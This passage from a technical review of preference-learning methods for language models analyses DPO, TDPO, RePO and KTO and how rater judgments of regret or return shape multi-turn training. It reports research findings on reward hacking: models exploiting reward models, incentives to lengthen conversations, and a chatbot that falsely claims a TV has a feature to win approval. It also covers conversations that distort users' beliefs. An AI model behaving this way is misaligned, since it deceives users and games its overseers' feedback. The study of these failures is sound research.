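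$$Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s_t)} + \beta\log Z(s_t).$$

$Z$ now depends on the text so far, which differs between the two responses, so it doesn't cancel as it did in DPO. But the value $V_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the average of $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the reference model's own choices, and it contains the same $Z$. Subtracting it gives

$$A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\big).$$

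The divergence is the term left after averaging. In the two-token tree with $\beta = 1$ and a coin-flip reference, X after A has a log-ratio of 0.566, and the divergence there is 0.434. Their sum, 1, is how much better X is than a coin flip between X and Y.

The TDPO loss is the DPO loss with this divergence added to every token's log-ratio. The divergence is "forward", meaning it is weighted by the reference model's probabilities, so it grows quickly when the trained model stops using tokens that the reference would have written. DPO's divergence runs in the opposite direction and penalizes dropping those tokens less, so DPO can make a model's answers less varied.

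Training can lower the exact loss, TDPO1, by increasing the divergence along the preferred response, which is a drawback. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat that divergence as a fixed number during training and multiply the whole extra term by 0.5, and they call the result TDPO2. Neither change follows from the derivation.

They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Its accuracy relative to the preferred test responses was 59.4% with DPO, 60.1% with TDPO1 and 67.3% with TDPO2. The entropy of its answers, a measure of variety, was 3.2, 4.7 and 4.9 respectively. The divergence term from the derivation made answers more varied, but nearly all the gain in accuracy came with the later adjustments. GPT-4 also judged TDPO2 the best of the tested methods on the MT-Bench questions. These results don't depend on whether raters judge by regret.

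### Counting who wrote the text

Cho and colleagues object that CPL treats every clip as if an expert produced it. They define regret as the value of the best policy minus what the policy that produced the clip would go on to achieve. Suppose a poor policy does better after moving to one state and an expert policy does better after moving to another. A learner that isn't given the policy's identity receives contradictory preferences and models them as noise.

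On six simulated robot-arm tasks with four datasets each, Cho and colleagues' method beat CPL in 22 of 24 settings and a reward-based method in 14. But a program labelled the clips by estimated regret, so the experiment shows how well the method works when labels follow regret, not whether people's labels do. They also tested the method without knowing which controller had produced each clip, by assuming one that was certain to take each recorded action. This assumption reduced performance slightly when one controller had produced all the data and much more when several had.

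In text, each token leads to exactly one next state, so a learner can't mistake a writer's weakness for bad luck. Kim and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Cho's, acknowledge this and give a different reason for using regret in language models, based on how people think.

They argue that people judge a partial answer by imagining where it leads. In one of their examples, Alice eats three eggs a day, and the problem is to find how many dozen she eats in four weeks. A solution that has only reached 21 eggs a week hasn't answered the question, but a reader can see that multiplying by 4 and dividing by 12 will give 7. They also argue that people compare a decision with what else could have happened. A choice that succeeded but would usually have failed may look worse than one that brought a smaller reward but would nearly always have worked.

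Their argument is plausible for intermediate steps, and they support it with psychological research on mental simulation and imagined alternatives, but they ran no rater study of their own. It is also unclear how much the argument explains about complete answers, where the reader doesn't need to imagine an ending. Their second example needs an element of chance, which ordinary text generation lacks after each token is chosen.

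### RePO's regret formula

Call the policy that produced a response the writer, $\mu$. (Researchers call it the behaviour policy.) RePO defines the regret of a token as $V^*(s_t) - Q^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)$, the best achievable value minus what this writer would achieve after the token. Kim and colleagues prove that

$$-\text{regret}_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{l>0}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_{t+l})\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_{t+l})\big)\Big].$$

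The first term is DPO's log-ratio. The second measures how far the writer is expected to diverge from the best policy at later tokens. It has no discount here, although the general version allows one. In the tree, the value after A is 1.434 under the best policy and 1 if a coin flip picks the next token. The loss of 0.434 equals the divergence between the coin flip and the best policy at that point. If the writer is already the best policy, the second term is zero and the objective reduces to DPO.

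Unlike ordinary regret, RePO's version doesn't reduce to return on finished answers, because at each token it subtracts the writer's expected later shortfall. The table shows the scores each method gives under its own best policy, assuming for RePO a writer that chooses tokens by coin flip.

| | DPO | TDPO1 | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.194 | 0 | −0.240 |
| B | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |
| X after A | 0.566 | 1 | 0.566 |
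| X after B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AX minus BX | 1 | 1 | 0.566 |
| Predicted share choosing AX | 73% | 73% | 64% |

The choice of method therefore matters even with unlimited labels on finished answers. Suppose the labels for every pair follow return, so that, for example, 73% choose AX over BX. All three losses can fit these labels perfectly, but they produce different models. DPO writes A 61% of the time and AX 53%. TDPO1 writes A 50% of the time and AX 44%, because it chooses each token as if the reference model would write the rest. RePO writes A 70% of the time and AX 62%, to offset the credit withheld from A. On the original objective, the average reward minus the penalty, DPO scores 1.24 and the other two about 1.22.

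RePO would have the advantage if raters judged by its version of regret, but with finished answers that seems to require information they don't have. Suppose the best policy and the coin flip both write AX. Raters who see only the text can't tell the two copies apart, yet RePO gives one a score of 0.760 and the other 0.326, and predicts that 61% of raters will prefer the first.

### Estimating the writer's future

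Computing the second term exactly would require many continuations from every token. RePO instead uses the rest of the actual response as a single sample and averages over the remaining tokens:

$$\text{score}_t = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t)} + \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{t+l})}{\mu(y_{t+l})}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and each probability is conditional on the text before the token. The method needs the writer's probability for each token, which Kim and colleagues saved when they generated the data. For data without this record, they propose RePO_det, which assumes the writer was certain of every token, so $\mu = 1$, $\log \mu = 0$, and only the trained model's probabilities remain in the second term.

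The average gives later tokens more weight, a side effect the paper doesn't discuss, because each token appears in the averages for all the tokens before it. When the scores for a four-token response are added up, the tokens' log-probabilities have total weights of 1, 1.33, 1.83 and 2.83. In a 400-token response, the middle token has a weight of about 1.7 and the last about 7.6. The writer's probabilities are fixed numbers, so they can change how much a pair counts in training but not how the update is divided among its tokens. If the code follows the formula token by token, RePO is in effect a weighted DPO that emphasises the end of each response.

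The RePO_det formula also gives longer answers lower scores when their token probabilities are similar. Before training, an answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.7 scores about −142 if it has 400 tokens and −107 if it has 300. At RePO's setting of $\beta = 1$, a pair of such answers has a loss of about 36 if the longer one won and almost none if the shorter one won. Unless the code rescales these scores, the model would learn mainly from pairs in which the longer answer won.

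### Results on preferences and mathematics

For the preference experiments, Kim and colleagues took 16,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Four Qwen models, ranging from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered every prompt. The best-scoring answer became the preferred response, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected response. For mathematics, a seven-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each training problem, and the team paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They report about 69,000 pairs in the main text and 63,000 in the appendix.

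They trained the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3, which had no prior instruction training. One of the rival methods, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), raises the log-ratio of each good response and lowers that of each bad one relative to a common baseline, instead of comparing responses directly. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, win rates on Arena-Hard, and the percentage of problems solved on the school-level GSM8K and the harder MATH.

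| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 1.7B | AlpacaEval 2, 4B | Arena-Hard, 4B | GSM8K, 4B | MATH, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3 | 12.8 | 25.4 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 23.9 | 32.9 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| TDPO | 12.2 | 18.0 | 30.9 | 90.7 | 62.8 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 52.3 | 63.9 | 90.8 | 67.4 |
| RePO | 36.6 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 90.6 | 65.5 |
| RePO_det | 35.0 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 91.1 | 65.7 |

RePO's lead of 22 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is far too large to come from the choice of questions. In the preference experiments, all methods used the same learning rate, chosen by a search on the smaller model. RePO_det also did well on data from other models. When trained on solutions by Qwen models, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B solved 46.5% of MATH problems with RePO_det, 42.8% with KTO and 34.6% with DPO, compared with 42.2% before training. On GSM8K, RePO_det lowered accuracy slightly,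 from 82.0% to 80.4%. Overall, the new loss seems to be a real improvement on DPO in this set-up.

TDPO's results on preferences may be weak because it has a term meant to keep the model near the reference, which is a disadvantage when the reference is a base model that barely follows instructions. The same term helped on MATH, where DPO made the 4B model worse than it was before training.

Knowing the writer seems to contribute little. On AlpacaEval 2, RePO beat RePO_det by 1.7 points with the smaller model and 3.4 with the larger, about the size of the sampling error. The two were nearly equal on mathematics at 4B. This is a problem for explanations based on the writer's future behaviour, because RePO_det assumes a writer that never existed. Cho's robot experiments suggest the gap should have been larger, since four different models wrote the preference data.

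### Does the gain show that raters judge by regret?

Kim and colleagues attribute the gains to modelling how people form preferences, but no people labelled the data. They describe the preference datasets as human-annotated in the conference abstract, but state in the appendix that GPT-5-mini rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Their prompt told it to evaluate each text separately and didn't ask how an answer might have continued or what a better alternative would have been. The mathematics labels came from comparing final answers with the known solutions. Gains from training on such labels can't be evidence about human judgment, although an AI judge may have absorbed some human habits.

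KTO's results are also a problem for this explanation. KTO closes 19 points of the 22-point gap between DPO and RePO on AlpacaEval 2 at 4B, beats RePO on Arena-Hard, and scores highest on MATH, yet it is not based on any assumption about continuations or regret. Its theory draws on the psychological finding that people mind losses more than they value gains, but Kim and colleagues gave the two equal weight. KTO's success suggests that something in DPO's loss works badly here and that a regret term is only one way to improve it.

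The mathematics baselines are weaker than they look. Kim and colleagues tuned settings only for the two versions of RePO, which were then trained with a learning rate ten times higher than every other method's. The 4B DPO baseline also solves 56.7% of MATH problems in the paper's main comparison but 63.7% in a later table. RePO scores 65.5% in both, so its lead is either about 9 points or about 2.

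A further test sampled answers from each trained model with five random seeds. At 4B, KTO solved 66.7% of MATH problems and RePO 63.8%, with standard deviations below half a point. KTO also led on GSM8K, 91.7% to 89.4%. At 1.7B, RePO clearly beat KTO on Minerva, a set of harder problems (20.5% to 16.4%). The seeds varied only how answers were sampled, so another training run could change the order.

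### Removing the ends of correct solutions

One experiment tests whether RePO already contains a preference that DPO has to learn from data. Kim and colleagues took correct solutions, removed the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, and labelled the complete solution as better than the shortened one. They added about 30,000 such pairs to the training data.

| Model | Method | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
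|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | DPO | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | RePO | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | DPO | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | RePO | 90.6 | 91.0 |

DPO improved steadily as the number of extra pairs increased, while RePO hardly changed and stayed ahead. DPO's token scores also moved closer to RePO's. Kim and colleagues conclude that regret has a built-in bias against incomplete solutions, which matches how people judge them.

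The result also has a simpler explanation. The two versions of a solution begin with the same words, whose updates cancel under DPO, leaving an update that makes the removed ending more likely. The extra pairs therefore teach DPO to put more weight on the ends of correct solutions, where the final answer is. RePO's averaging already does that, so these pairs would add little to RePO. The result supports the idea that these endings matter for mathematics, but it could occur even if raters don't feel regret.

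The proof behind the claimed bias also seems to contain a sign error. Kim and colleagues try to show that the last token of an accepted solution has no more regret than earlier tokens have on average, provided that the writer is closer to the best policy than to the reference model. In the proof, they reverse the sign of this condition. Suppose an answer has two tokens and the first alone decides whether it earns 2 or 0. The reference model is equally likely to choose either first token, $\beta = 1$, and the writer follows the best policy. The last token then has more regret on average than the first (0 versus −0.33), so the claim fails.

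### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A team could run part of the test without raters by training DPO with RePO's token weights but without the writer's probabilities, and training RePO with the wrong writers' probabilities. If both matched the original RePO after equal tuning and several training runs, the gain would come from the weights. If using the correct writers' probabilities made a consistent difference, RePO's formula would have captured something useful about the data.

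A separate experiment with specially written unfinished answers could settle whether the formula describes raters. Raters would compare two openings after learning whether a weak or a strong model will complete them. In the tree, RePO predicts that 50% choose A over B if the second token is chosen by coin flip and 61% if the best policy chooses it. Return predicts no change, because the reward each opening has already earned is the same in both conditions. Regret measured against the best continuation also predicts no change, because that continuation is the same whoever writes next. About 300 independent labels in each condition would usually be enough to detect the shift.

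## Raters and conversations: when the future counts in a comparison

So far, a language model has written all the text that follows a token, but in a conversation the user writes some of it. If we treat each whole response as one action, the state is the conversation up to that point, and the next state includes a user message that the model can't fully predict. Knox and colleagues made their 2023 argument about whole responses, and they take no position on whether the tokens inside a response need separate credit.

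### Each turn treated as the last

In standard training, the language model takes a conversation history from a dataset, writes one reply and receives a score for it. The user's likely response can affect the score only if the rater thought about it. Knox and colleagues describe this as setting the discount factor to 0, which gives later turns no weight. They argue that if the score is a reward, this choice needs a justification that nobody has given, because rewards are meant to be added up over a whole task.

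Comparisons of two single replies can't show how much weight to give later turns. Each side contains one reward, so the return model predicts the same choices whether the developer counts later turns in full or ignores them. Knox and colleagues (2022) prove that if raters judge by return, even unlimited comparisons of single steps may fail to determine which policy is best.

The problem disappears if raters judge by regret. The best reply then has an advantage of 0 in every situation, so the discount no longer matters. A developer who picks the highest-scoring reply at each turn also gets the best conversation.

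Suppose a user asks an ambiguous question. A direct answer, based on a guess at what the user meant, is worth 1 and ends the exchange. A clarifying question is worth 0 in itself but leads to an answer worth 2. The value at the start is therefore 2, so the direct answer has a regret of 2 − 1 = 1 and the clarifying question has a regret of 2 − (0 + 2) = 0.

| What raters judge | Score of direct answer | Score of question | Predicted choice | Result of maximising each turn alone |
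|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of this reply | 1 | 0 | 73% direct answer | Direct answer, worth 1 in total |
| Regret, sign reversed | −1 | 0 | 73% question | Question, worth 2 in total |

The code is the same in both rows. For finished answers to a single question, the two readings predict the same labels, but here they predict opposite labels, which lead to different models. As long as training goes turn by turn, the resulting model depends on whether the raters looked ahead, not on what the developer believes about the labels.

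The comparison also depends on whose continuation raters imagine, as it did for unfinished answers. A weak model may ask a good question and then make poor use of the user's reply. If its next answer would be worth only 0.5, it would do better to answer directly until it improves.

### Adding up scores over turns

A developer who wants a model to plan ahead might add up its scores over a whole conversation. This would be safe if the scores were exact optimal advantages, but scores learned from comparisons include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Each turn's prompt is the conversation so far, so every turn adds its own constant to the total, and the model can change the total by making the conversation longer or shorter.

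Suppose the model in the example could also ask a second, pointless question before giving the same answer. This question wastes the user's time and has an advantage of −0.5. The table shows the total score of each conversation.

| Conversation | Exact advantages | 1 added to every turn | 1.5 subtracted from every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −1 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Question, answer | 0 | 2 | −3 |
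| Question, pointless question, answer | −0.5 | 2.5 | −5 |

All three sets of scores fit the turn-by-turn labels equally well. But adding 1 gives the model an incentive to prolong the conversation, and subtracting 1.5 gives it an incentive to skip even the useful question. Treating the scores as rewards doesn't help, because the labels don't determine the constants in rewards either.

Knox and colleagues found this bias in small grid worlds, using regret-based preferences generated by a program. They compared an agent that used the learned advantages as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those fitted one explanation. An agent never finishes if it can collect a positive total by walking in a loop, and it always finishes if every loop loses something. An extra turn in a conversation can have the same effect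 as a loop, even though a conversation can't return to an earlier state.

Their remedy was to include in the comparisons steps after the end of the task, where the reward is always zero. This moved the best score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. For conversations, a similar remedy would be to compare finished exchanges of different lengths. With 1 added to every turn, the scores predict that 62% of raters will prefer the conversation with the pointless question, while the exact advantages predict 38%, so the error would show up in the labels.

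Averaging the scores over turns removes the effect of a constant that is the same everywhere, but it changes the goal. If the scores are the true rewards, the direct answer averages 1, and the question followed by its answer averages (0 + 2)/2 = 1, so the model no longer gains by asking. Even with averaging, the model can raise its score by steering towards topics with higher constants.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses such an average when training with simulated users. The policy still exploited the reward model in the same ways as in single-turn training. For example, its replies often began with "Okay", and in a multi-turn conversation these openings become part of the history that the reward model reads.

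Other researchers take rewards from the environment, so the rewards have a true zero point. *UserRL* (2025) uses training environments that return a reward at each turn, and tests several ways of assigning credit. One gives every turn the same reward. Another gives each turn its own reward plus the discounted rewards of later turns, so with a 10% discount per turn, the clarifying question would get 1.8 and the answer 2. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward can depend on the customer's next message, which may show that the customer has bought something or that a problem is solved. A sale is easy to measure, but the customer may later regret it.

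### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise customers. It argues that a rater who predicts the consequences of a reply must rely partly on the reply itself, so a model can raise its score by making the rater too optimistic.

Their utility scale shows how this could reverse a comparison. A customer gets 1 for finding the cheapest suitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for buying a product without a required feature. Suppose none of the televisions on sale has the required 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer leaves with 0. A dishonest one claims that the cheapest television has it, and the customer buys it expecting 1 but gets −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of raters who look ahead would prefer the dishonest reply at the end of the conversation, but 73% would prefer the honest one after seeing the outcome.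 A rater who counted only what the customer had received by the end of the conversation would be indifferent.

Turn-by-turn training can still be harmful even when raters weigh the future. The learned score is an optimal advantage only if the raters' expectations are accurate, and here the model being trained can corrupt those expectations.

Liang and colleagues propose showing raters the consequences of a response before asking them to judge it. Real consequences are slow to appear and may be harmful, so a language model simulates them. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't gain by distorting it as long as the simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input.

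If raters see enough steps of hindsight, their judgments provably approach those of a rater who sees every consequence. With a discount of 0.9 per step and rewards between 0 and 1, the error in the difference between two scores can be as large as 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. An error of 3.1 could reverse almost any preference, so the guarantee is of little use when important consequences arrive late.

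Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, played the customers and judged the conversations, so no people labelled the training data. It produced 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, restaurants and courses). When it judged the shopping conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. When it learned something about the outcome before judging, both rose.

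The team then tested two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 200 people recruited online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the version trained on immediate feedback and ten used the version trained on hindsight. They chose questions from a short menu, received answers written in advance and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the item.

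| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, although one chatbot was much worse for its customers. For that chatbot, the first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. These were real people, so the experiment is good evidence that immediate human ratings can miss consequences that matter to the raters themselves. (The regret rate comes from buyers' decisions to keep or return the item. It isn't the sum of advantages that Knox and colleagues call regret.)

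However, the experiment can't show whether people judge by return or by regret. Participants may have thought carefully about the purchase and still been wrong, because only the chatbot could see the products' features. They also rated single conversations, so the ratings don't show which of two replies they would have chosen.

Liang and colleagues also checked their simulated customer, a language model, against people. Thirty participants compared two chatbots in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model in all ten. The model's purchases matched theirs 95% of the time. But with only ten scenarios, the true rate of majority agreement could still be about 70%, and a majority vote doesn't show how much the participants disagreed.

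### Clarifying questions and simulated users

Current models often guess what a user means instead of asking. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that labelling causes this, because raters who see a single reply may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question. They propose "double-turn" labels, where the rater answers the clarifying question and sees the model's next reply before judging.

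They simulated these raters too. Their data contain factual questions that human annotators had answered differently depending on how they understood them. Each answer was assigned a simulated user who wanted it. A reply ranked higher if it led more of these users to the answer they expected. Direct answers won ties, to discourage replies that asked unnecessary questions.

The table's F1 scores measure how well a system's answers to 1,960 test questions matched the answers its users expected. GPT-4 simulated the users. The single-turn labels came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons.

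| System | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3, 8B | Gemma, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn labels beat single-turn labels by 4 to 6 points with every model. Part of the gain may come from the labels' access to the correct answers, which the single-turn reward model lacked. The way the labels use the later turn also matters, because a second method, which scored a question by how probable it made the correct answers, did worse than the single-turn labels with Llama 2 (27.2 against 28.3).

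The comparison also doesn't test the speculation that raters undervalue a clarifying question next to a direct answer, because both sets of labels come from ranking clarifying questions against each other.

A separate system could choose between asking and answering. After double-turn training it asked a question in 56 to 61% of cases and scored between 24.3 and 29.1, below the systems that always asked. With Llama 2, its decisions matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% expected if it had asked equally often but at random. It was better at recognising questions it could answer correctly without asking (61.9% against 55.4%).

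### Comparing whole conversations

Another solution is to ask for preferences only between complete conversations. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that a rater can hardly judge a clarifying question without seeing the user's response and what the chatbot does with it. Judging each step can also mislead. For example, a seller's very high opening price may look like a mistake even when it is part of a good strategy.

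When raters give one verdict per conversation, there is no separate constant at each turn to exploit. In the clarifying-question example, they would compare a total of 1 with a total of 2, and 73% would choose the conversation with the question, whether they judged by return or by regret.

The user's reply does add luck. Suppose the question leads to an answer worth 10 one time in five, and the user gives up otherwise. The question is still worth 2 on average, but the direct answer wins 58% of comparisons. A developer who fits a score to each conversation and maximises the average would choose the question. Lang and colleagues' main algorithm drops the scores and looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other. Without its penalty, the algorithm would select the direct answer.

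Lang and colleagues tested their methods on a small language model acting as a teacher, with a Gemini model as the student. Gemini also provided the preferences, using written principles of effective learning. Training on whole conversations beat the single-turn baselines, and their preference-based algorithm beat a version with a learned reward. In a simulated car sale, learning from comparisons did about as well as learning from the sale price. Despite the paper's title, these results don't involve human raters.

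Standard datasets are poorly suited to this approach. *MUSIC* (2025) observes that their paired conversations differ mainly in the last turn, so a reward model is trained on few pairs that differ throughout. *MUSIC* generates such pairs and adds them to the training data. The resulting reward model's judgments of multi-turn conversations matched Gemini 1.5 Pro's more often, but this test again compares one model with another.

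*InterMT* (2025) uses human feedback on conversations with text and images, and describes two ways to train on it. One uses prefix preferences, which compare replies to the same history. The other uses chain preferences, which compare whole conversations that begin with the same question. Suppose two conversations are identical until one reply. If raters fully anticipated what would follow each version of that reply, and the conversations continued as they expected, their prefix preferences should agree with the chain preferences. Researchers could therefore use a dataset with both kinds of label for the same replies to measure how far raters look ahead.

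### What is known about human raters

People may disagree less with automatic judges once they can see how a clarification turned out, but the evidence is thin. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations about the same question and chose the better final answer. They saw no difference in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they agreed with a language-model judge 41 times (72%, 95% interval 59% to 82%). Because they judged final answers, the result doesn't show what they would have thought of the clarifying questions beforehand.

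Approval from real users raises the same concern as the shopping experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, and separate data from users who had submitted feedback, looking for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. In the feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this more often than the baseline rate. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

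This fits the idea that approval in the moment doesn't reflect later harms, but doesn't prove it. The users who later expressed regret weren't necessarily the ones who gave a thumbs-up, and people who submit feedback may differ from other users. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may also reflect a lasting wish to defer to an assistant.

The best evidence that people judge by regret still comes from the grid-world experiments of Knox and colleagues, but it can show very little about how people judge text. Their participants knew the rewards, and every move had a predictable result, whereas someone rating a chatbot has to guess how a stranger will reply.

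Developers might try to teach raters to look ahead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training people to follow a particular preference model made their choices in a driving game conform closely to it. But when participants had to apply the training in a new domain, their choices didn't conform to any one model, possibly because the task was too tiring. Chatbot raters often switch between domains, so they may have the same difficulty.

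There appears to be no published study in which people choose between a clarifying question and a direct answer, then choose again after reading how both conversations ended. Without one, nobody knows how often raters' choices resemble the first row of the clarifying-question table and how often they resemble the second. There also seems to be no published study that trains two chatbots on human labels that differ only in whether the raters saw the later turns. Such a study would show how much seeing those turns affects the resulting model.
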